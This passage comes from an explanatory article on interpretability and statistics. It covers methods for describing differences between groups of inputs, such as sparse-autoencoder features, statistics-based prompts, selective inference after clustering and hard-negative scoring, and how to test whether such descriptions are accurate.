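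As Tjuatja and Neubig describe it, the prompt contains only members of the group. The second round can therefore reveal that a label doesn't fit the examples, but not that it also fits too many phrases outside the group. For example, fifty phrases containing "if you were" may favour one model while thousands of other phrases containing it don't, and the label would cover them all. To check for this, an analyst could collect new phrases that match the label and compare the two models on those. Tjuatja and Neubig also rewrote inaccurate automatic labels by hand and discarded groups that no label fitted.

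### Counting features before writing the description

A method that reads only a sample of the documents can easily miss a rare difference. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) check every document for tens of thousands of features before writing any descriptions. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite another model's internal activity as a few active features, many of which match a readable concept such as "mentions of dogs". The researchers pass each document through a language model, the reader, and record which features become active. The documents can come from any source, because the researchers are studying the texts and not the reader.

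Each feature already has a label. To write one, a language model compares ten phrases that activate the feature with ten that don't, so the labels are themselves contrastive descriptions, with random text as the comparison group. The features' frequencies then give the difference between sets of documents:

difference = share of target documents with the feature − highest share in any other set

This score is the smallest of the differences between the group's average and each other group's average, so with only one other group it is the usual difference in averages. For group A of the reviews, a feature for "great" would score 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, because B's share of 0.3 is the higher of the other two groups' shares. This is as strict as the minimum that Bioconductor describes for marker genes. It excludes a habit that a model shares with just one of nine others, even if the other eight lack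 it.

Jiang and colleagues first tried to recover known differences. They compared film descriptions from one genre with those from other genres, and chatbot answers with the same answers rewritten in one of 13 tones. GPT-5 scored how closely the five largest differences matched the true one, giving half a point for related answers. The scores averaged 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. Some labels were only indirectly right. For example, when answers were rewritten in an "organized" tone, the top feature was about transitions between questions and answers in educational material.

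As a baseline, they gave both sets to GPT-5 and asked for the main difference in one sentence. GPT-5's answers scored 0.90 for genres and 0.78 for tones. When two sets have one clear difference, asking a strong model directly works about as well as their method.

The features were more useful for comparing one chatbot's answers with those of nine others. A language model turned the largest differences into at most ten descriptions, and another checked each description against every answer. Jiang and colleagues compared the results with two baselines in which a language model listed the differences between answers to the same question, then either summarised or clustered them. In these larger comparisons, more of the feature-based descriptions passed the check, and the method used 3.5 million tokens, compared with 25 to 28 million for the baselines. With only two sets to compare, the difference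 in token use was smaller, and the feature-based descriptions covered about as many answers as the baselines' descriptions, or slightly fewer.

The methods often agreed on the main finding. Both the features and the clustering baseline showed that the chatbot Grok-4 ends its answers with an offer of further help about 46 percentage points more often than the next model. But each method missed things. For another model, GPT-OSS-120B, only the features revealed a large number of garbled characters, and only the baselines showed that it often adds a short summary headed "TL;DR".

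Many of the differences were true but trivial. In one comparison, a model solved programming problems with and without a note that it was being evaluated. The share of answers that stated the problem's objective, often with the words "The problem asks us to", was 23 percentage points higher with the note. The share that used "The" to introduce a problem statement was 19 points higher, and the share with certain punctuation marks at the end of a phrase was 16 points higher. That "The" is probably the first word of "The problem asks us to". A statistical threshold would not remove these differences because they are real, so a reader has to notice that several of them describe one habit.

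*LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to images. For each feature of a sparse autoencoder, it compares how strongly the feature is active in the two sets, not just how often. It uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the two distributions of activation strength are identical and grows as they separate. The difference in means then shows which set has more of the feature.

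This can find only concepts that have a feature, so a second procedure looks for other differences. A small classifier learns to tell the two sets apart and picks the few images most typical of each, usually fewer than ten. Other models caption these images and summarise the difference. Because so few images need captions, the procedure takes little compute. But the images are extreme cases, so the description may exaggerate the difference, and an analyst would still need to count how many images it fits.

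Flora and colleagues tested the method on rare differences. In one example, both sets contain photographs of dogs, but about 5% of one set also show a surfboard and about 5% of the other a motorcycle. A random sample of 20 images from the first set has a 36% chance of containing no surfboard. If 1% of the images had one, the chance would be 82%. Even when a surfboard appears in one of the 20 images, a language model would probably not mention it.

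Across six kinds of object, the descriptions from features had an average similarity of 0.55 to the correct word, compared with 0.30 for VisDiff. VisDiff's descriptions also tended to get worse as the difference became rarer, while those from features did not. The similarity score compares numerical representations of the two texts, so it isn't the percentage of descriptions that were right. When the correct answer is a single word, a short label may score higher than an equally good longer phrase.

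### Giving the model statistics instead of examples

For a table of measurements, the analyst can compute the differences between groups first and have the language model put them into words. *LangLasso* (Buchmüller, Collaris and colleagues, 2026) compares this with showing the model the data. The tool plots a dataset as points on a plane, and the user draws a loop around a cluster. GPT-5-mini then describes how the selected points differ from all the others. The prompt contains one of three kinds of evidence about the selected points and the others: summary statistics for each feature, a random 20% of the rows, or all the rows.

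In tests on four datasets, the model's descriptions were most reliable when it was given the statistics. For bank customers who had accepted an offer, the model correctly reported that calls lasted 537 seconds on average, compared with 223 for the others. It also reported that customers without a housing loan accepted the offer more often than those with one (57% against 36.6%). When given a sample of rows instead, it missed this link.

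In another cluster of bank customers, everyone had a personal loan. The model said so when given the statistics, but when given a sample of rows it wrote only that such loans were "very common". It also gave −1 as the value of a feature whose average was 0.36, and in one of three attempts it left out account balance, one of the clearest differences. In a dataset of shoppers, it added claims that the data didn't support, such as a greater willingness to accept promotions. These errors are hard to spot because the wrong sentences read as smoothly as the correct ones. Showing the model all the rows gave richer but often vaguer descriptions, and two of the four datasets were too large to fit in the prompt.

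The comparison somewhat favours prompts that include the statistics, because Buchmüller and colleagues checked the descriptions against figures they had computed themselves, and a model given those figures only had to copy them. Supplying the statistics still makes sense, since a simple program can do the arithmetic without errors and the language model doesn't need to.

The model contributes by choosing and combining the figures. In a dataset of foods, it summarised higher calcium, sodium, fat and saturated fat as higher "mineral and fat-related values". A logistic regression would have listed each nutrient separately.

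Statistics also share the weaknesses of averages. One cluster of penguins contained several species, but the model mentioned only "broad variability". None of the three prompts led it to recognise the mixture, even when it was shown the rows. Buchmüller and colleagues suggest combining statistics with examples but have not tested this. Splitting a mixed cluster first and describing each part separately might work better.

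## How to test whether a group description is right

A group description may make up to three claims, each of which needs its own measure: that it fits the members, that it separates them from the comparison group, and that it names what the network used to group them.

The table shows invented results for the earlier case, in which a network groups reviews by sentence structure but an inspector given only word counts outputs "masterpiece".

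| Claim | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It fits the members | coverage | 80% of members contain the word |
| It separates them from the comparison group | AUC on new reviews | 0.85, since 10% of comparison reviews contain the word |
| It names what the network used | share of members that change group when someone replaces the word | 3% |

The description has good coverage and a good AUC, so it identifies members well, but it is wrong about why the network groups them. Replacing "masterpiece" with "triumph" moves only 3% of the members to another group, compared with 2% for replacing an unrelated noun. Splitting long sentences into short ones without changing the vocabulary moves 70%.

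Other combinations are possible. "Film" fits nearly every review in group A but doesn't distinguish it from the other group. A suppressor variable can affect the grouping even if it doesn't differ between the groups.

### Coverage, separation and edits

Vague descriptions have high coverage, so coverage means little without an error rate or an AUC. The AUC has to come from inputs the inspector has not seen, because a regression with thousands of word features can fit a small training set perfectly. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two virtues of an explanation. It is accurate if it fits the data available when someone formed it, and fruitful if it also fits data that came later.

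When a group is rare, a description can have a high AUC even though most of the inputs it fits are outside the group. Suppose 1% of all inputs belong to a group, and a description fits 90% of the members and 5% of everything else. Its AUC is 0.925, but only 15% of the inputs it fits are members. A test set with equal numbers of members and outsiders would not reveal this.

To test whether the network used a feature, the analyst changes that feature in some of the group's members, runs the edited inputs through the network and the grouping procedure, and counts how many move to a different group. As a control, the analyst makes an equally large edit to an unrelated feature. The analyst can also add the feature to comparison inputs and count how many enter the group.

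A negative result is not conclusive. If a review contains "masterpiece", "brilliant" and "superb", the network may rely on all three and keep the review in its group when only one is removed. Changing all three together would test this. Positive results can also mislead, because an edit may produce an unnatural input that disturbs the network in some other way. Deletion tests on images raise the same concern.

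The result also depends on whether related features change along with the edited one. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues give an example where one feature, *x*₁, equals the target minus a second feature, *x*₂. The best model adds the two features, so *x*₂ cancels and the output is always the target. If *x*₂ rises in the real world, *x*₁ falls by the same amount and the output stays the same. But if an analyst raises *x*₂ in the data file and leaves *x*₁ alone, the output rises. Editing one feature alone shows what the network computes, but to predict how the network would treat real inputs with more of that feature, the analyst has to change the related features too.

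### Circular evidence

If we split a sample of 1,000 numbers from a single bell-shaped population at the median and call the halves two groups, an inspector given the numbers needs only one threshold to reach an AUC of 1. The upper half averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the middle and the lower half about 0.8 below, so the group averages differ by about 1.6 standard deviations even though all the numbers come from one population.

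Testing on new data does not expose the problem, because someone has to assign the new numbers to groups, and the obvious way is to use the same threshold, which gives an AUC of 1 again. Using a different feature does not help much either. If a second feature has a correlation of 0.5 with the first, its average differs by 0.8 standard deviations between the halves, and an inspector given only this feature reaches an AUC of 0.73.

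The inspector is right that the threshold separates the groups, but it would be wrong to conclude from the AUC that the data contain two kinds of thing.

An ordinary significance test has the same weakness. It gives a *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true averages were equal. The calculation assumes that someone fixed the groups before seeing the data. If just 100 numbers are split at their median, a standard t-test gives a *p*-value far below one in a billion. But the averages of the two halves differ by about 1.6 standard deviations in every sample split this way, so the observed difference is ordinary for such groups.

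Clustering algorithms do the same thing in more dimensions, because they look for groups whose members are close together and far from other groups. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated the effect on 90% confidence intervals, which should contain the true difference between two groups 90% of the time. After clustering, the intervals contained it in only 37% of datasets with no real clusters, 86% with moderately distinct clusters and 91% with very distinct ones. The error is therefore largest when it is unclear whether the groups are real, which is when an analyst most needs the test.

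### Significance tests that allow for clustering

Holding back part of the data does not make the test valid, as Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) show in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*. They drew 100 points from one population, clustered a training set, assigned each remaining point to a cluster according to its three nearest training points, and tested for a difference among only the newly assigned points. Over 2,000 repetitions, the *p*-values were still far too small, because the test reused the positions that had determined each point's cluster.

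Gao and colleagues use selective inference, which adjusts a test for the fact that the data determined what to test. Their method compares the observed difference only with differences possible in datasets where the algorithm returns the same two clusters. To find these, they move the two clusters closer together or further apart and work out at which distances the algorithm would still return them. In one illustration, the clusters' centres were 4 units apart, and the algorithm would have returned the same clusters at any distance of at least 2.8. The test therefore measures how unusual 4 is among distances of at least 2.8, whereas an ordinary test also counts shorter distances.

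One study applied both tests to 107 female penguins, clustered by bill and flipper length. When comparing two clusters that contained the same species, the ordinary test gave a *p*-value of 0.004 and the selective test gave 0.59. For two pairs of clusters with different species, the selective *p*-values were tiny, as they should be. But for three other such pairs they were 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71, although the clusters looked clearly different in a plot. A large selective *p*-value is therefore weak evidence that two groups are really one.

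*Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) extended the approach to k-means. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (Chen and Gao, 2023) adapted it to test one feature at a time, which is closer to what an inspector reports. In a simulation from the second paper, two populations differed in only two of ten correlated features. After k-means clustering, the ordinary test often found differences in the other features, while the selective test kept false findings at the intended rate.

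These tests require the features' variances and correlations, which an analyst seldom knows. Chen and Gao (2026), in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, remove this requirement for normally distributed data. In their simulations, the ordinary test found a difference in 85% to 100% of cases where there was none. They also clustered samples from leukaemia patients into three groups, two of which had the same most common diagnosis. For those two groups, the ordinary test gave a *p*-value of about two in a billion, and the new test gave 0.32. For the two pairs with different most common diagnoses, the new test gave 0.005 and 0.015. The shared diagnosis covered 67% of one group and 85% of the other, so there may be some real difference between them.

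Data thinning takes a different route by splitting every value instead of the list of inputs. Suppose a value *x* comes from a bell-shaped distribution with a known variance *σ*². The analyst draws a random number *r* with variance *σ*²/4 and forms two parts:

*x*/2 + *r* and *x*/2 − *r*

The covariance of the parts is *σ*²/4 − *σ*²/4 = 0, and for bell-shaped data this makes them independent. The analyst clusters the inputs using one part and compares the clusters using the other. In the median example, a number that lands in the upper half by chance is no more likely than any other to have a high second part, so the false difference disappears. A real difference between two populations would appear in both parts.

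If the analyst underestimates *σ*², the random numbers are too small, the covariance stays positive and some of the false difference returns. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) stresses that the two analyses must be independent for this reason. In Chen and Gao's simulations, thinning with an estimated covariance was more cautious than intended, finding a difference in about 2% of cases where there was none, instead of 5%.

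For counts, such as how often a word occurs, a similar method randomly splits each count into two smaller ones. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes this method and a third approach, which runs the whole analysis on artificial data with only one cluster to see what it would find by chance. The third approach is the easiest to adapt to an unusual grouping procedure because it needs no formula for when the procedure returns a given group. The selective tests need that formula, or at least many reruns of the clustering. However, the artificial inputs must be realistic in every way except for having one cluster, which is hard to achieve for text.

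### The input threshold in YASENN's groups

All these methods test whether the groups' true averages differ. An analyst studying a network may care more about whether the network treats the groups differently, which it could do even if they were two halves of one population. Conversely, YASENN's trees may divide inputs that the network treats alike.

The first tree takes the raw input. Suppose a network's output equals one feature with a bell-shaped distribution. A regression tree with one split minimizes squared error by cutting the feature in the middle, which gives the two halves of the median example. The network has no threshold there, since its output rises at the same rate on both sides. An inspector would still find the threshold and separate the groups perfectly.

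In the film review experiment, the first tree had a single question, about how often one word occurs. Each of the 16 codes includes an answer to it, so all members of a group are on the same side of that threshold, and an inspector that uses word counts can recover it. Zharov and colleagues do not name the word, but "bad" is a plausible guess, because the tree picks the word that best predicts the network's output, and the absence of "bad" was the top feature for both groups they inspected. If so, it ranked first partly because YASENN used that word to form the groups. For the digits, the first tree had up to four leaves, so a code can fix the answers to two questions about pixels.

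Testing the inspector on new reviews would not help, because their codes come from the same trees. The edit test can also pass automatically, because adding the word to a review moves it to the other leaf of the first tree and changes its code, whether or not the network reacts. The analyst should therefore check the rest of the code and the network's output separately.

To find out what else separates the groups, the analyst can limit the comparison to reviews that reached the same leaf of the first tree. These reviews are all on the same side of the threshold, so the inspector has to use some other difference. Deleting the word from the inspector's vocabulary works less well, because words that often occur with it can take its place.

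### Easy and hard negatives

A description's score depends on the inputs it has to exclude, which researchers call negatives. Suppose a feature in a language model is active only on plural nouns in texts about algebra, and its description is "plural nouns". The description fits every word on which the feature is active. If 10% of random words are plural nouns, the description's AUC against random words is 0.95. Its AUC against plural nouns from texts on other subjects is 0.5, because it fits all of those words too.

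Recent work on sparse autoencoders mostly scores a description by giving it to a language model with some texts and asking which ones activate the feature. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), the model chooses from four active and four inactive texts. The average score includes features whose description matches no active text, so failed descriptions lower the method's score.

*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses up to 64 examples of each kind. Its positive examples come only from the stronger half of the feature's activations, which makes the test easier because weak activations are often harder to describe. In a second test, the model judges whether the right words are highlighted in each text. In a quarter of the examples, the feature is active but the wrong words are highlighted. To reject these, the model needs a description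 that is right about particular words, not just the topic.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives each description two separate scores, one against 50 random texts in which the feature is inactive and another against up to 50 texts in which the feature is inactive but a similar one is active. The test texts come from different articles than those used to write the descriptions, and two language models each test the other's descriptions. This design also makes sense for groups. The description of a group of reviews, for example, would get one score against random reviews and another against the nearest group.

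McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, shows why random negatives are not enough. McCann examined 722 features from two language models, which experts had labelled by hand using only 235 different labels. 82% of the features shared their label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features, although the experts' notes described some of them as specific to algebra, scientific texts or several languages. On average, a reader who knew a feature's label would still be about as uncertain which feature it was as someone choosing among seven.

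This may overstate the problem, because features in different layers can do nearly the same job, and a shared label is then appropriate. The labels also averaged only three words. But the result shows that a label can be true of a feature without distinguishing it from other features.

McCann proposes a score that uses similar features as the negatives. The test picks, say, eight features that are active on many of the same texts as the described feature. For each one, it takes pairs of texts, one where only the described feature is active and one where only the similar feature is. A language model rates how well the description fits each text, and the score is the share of pairs in which the text with the described feature gets the higher rating. The description "plural nouns" would score about 0.5 against another feature for plural nouns. With four pairs for each of eight features, the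 test takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a single ordinary check.

Hard negatives can also be unfairly hard. In the median example, inputs just above and just below the median are almost identical, so even the correct description, "above the median", would be difficult to apply to them. A low score on hard negatives may mean that the description is too vague or that the groups have no clear boundary. Reading some of the misjudged inputs usually helps to tell which.

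A description that scores well against any set of negatives may still not name something the network learned. McCann cites studies in which sparse autoencoders trained on language models with random weights scored about as well as those trained on trained models. McCann also cites a study in which high scores did not reliably predict what happened when researchers changed a feature's activity.

### Stability

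An analyst can repeat the analysis with one thing changed and check whether the description stays the same. If it differs, how to interpret the difference depends on what the analyst changed.

| What varies | What stays the same | What a different description suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The sample of inputs | the grouping rule and the comparison group | several features are about equally good |
| The random seed of the clustering | the inputs and the network | the groups themselves depend on chance |
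| The random seed of the network's training | the training data | the networks may really work differently |
| The comparison group | the group | nothing is wrong, because the question has changed |

A simple way to compare two lists of words is to divide the number of words they share by the number of distinct words across both. Two lists of ten with seven words in common score 7/13, or 0.54. But this measure treats "Steven" and "Spielberg" as a complete mismatch, even if they appear in the same reviews. It is often more informative to apply both descriptions to the same inputs and count how often they agree on which ones belong to the group.

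Group 3 in one clustering run may be group 7 in the next if the random seed changes, so the analyst has to match groups by their members before comparing descriptions. If the members have changed, a new description should not be counted as an inspector error. YASENN's trees need no random seed, but retraining the network changes its activations. McCann cites two studies in which nearly identical training runs of sparse autoencoders produced different sets of features, so a description built from such features may change in a new run even if the inputs and the language model stay the same.

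Changing the comparison group still helps show how general a feature is, since some features, like "great" for group A of the reviews, distinguish a group from several comparison groups.

A description can be stable across samples and still be wrong. If two people each draw 1,000 numbers from the same bell-shaped population and split their samples at the median, their thresholds will classify about 98% of the population the same way. The description "above the median" would be stable, even though all the numbers come from one population. Similarly, the word "masterpiece" could top the list in every sample as long as the same people kept writing the reviews.

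### Studies with people

A description may pass all these tests and still not help anyone. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, tested whether contrast helps people predict what a model will do. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, and judged which one GPT-2 was more likely to have predicted. In most cases they also saw an explanation that coloured each word of the sentence by its influence. Ordinary explanations showed why the model chose its word, and contrastive ones showed why it chose that word instead of the other.

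The study measured influence in two ways, by gradient times input and by erasing one word at a time. Each row of the table covers 800 judgements.

| Explanation | Correct predictions | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Gradient times input, ordinary | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Gradient times input, contrastive | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, ordinary | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 64.9% |

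Yin and Neubig report that contrast significantly improved accuracy with both methods, after allowing for differences between students and between word pairs. But the improvements were only 13 and 12 more correct answers out of 800, which could easily be due to chance in a simple comparison of the percentages. When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, students with contrastive explanations were right 52% of the time, little better than guessing. With erasure, contrast raised the share of explanations that students found useful by 18 percentage points but accuracy by only 1.5, so ratings of usefulness are a poor substitute for testing what people can do.

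The task also suited contrastive explanations, because the students chose between the same two words the explanation contrasted. Each explanation covered a single prediction, so the results may not carry over to groups.

Studies of group descriptions have mostly compared different formats. Ofek's participants rated rules and a single table row, which differ in much more than whether they involve a contrast. The tests of prototypes and criticisms included no contrastive description.

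A fairer test would give two sets of people descriptions of the same group, matched in format and length, with one description computed from the members alone and the other by contrast. Researchers could borrow the design of *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which uses a language model instead of people. The model sees either the images that activate a feature most, or both those and the images that activate it least, and then predicts which of two new images will activate the feature more. For groups, the new inputs should include both near misses from the comparison group and inputs unlike any in the data. A contrastive description would probably help more with the near misses and a self-descriptive one with the unfamiliar inputs, so a study that used only one kind of input could favour one description over the other.
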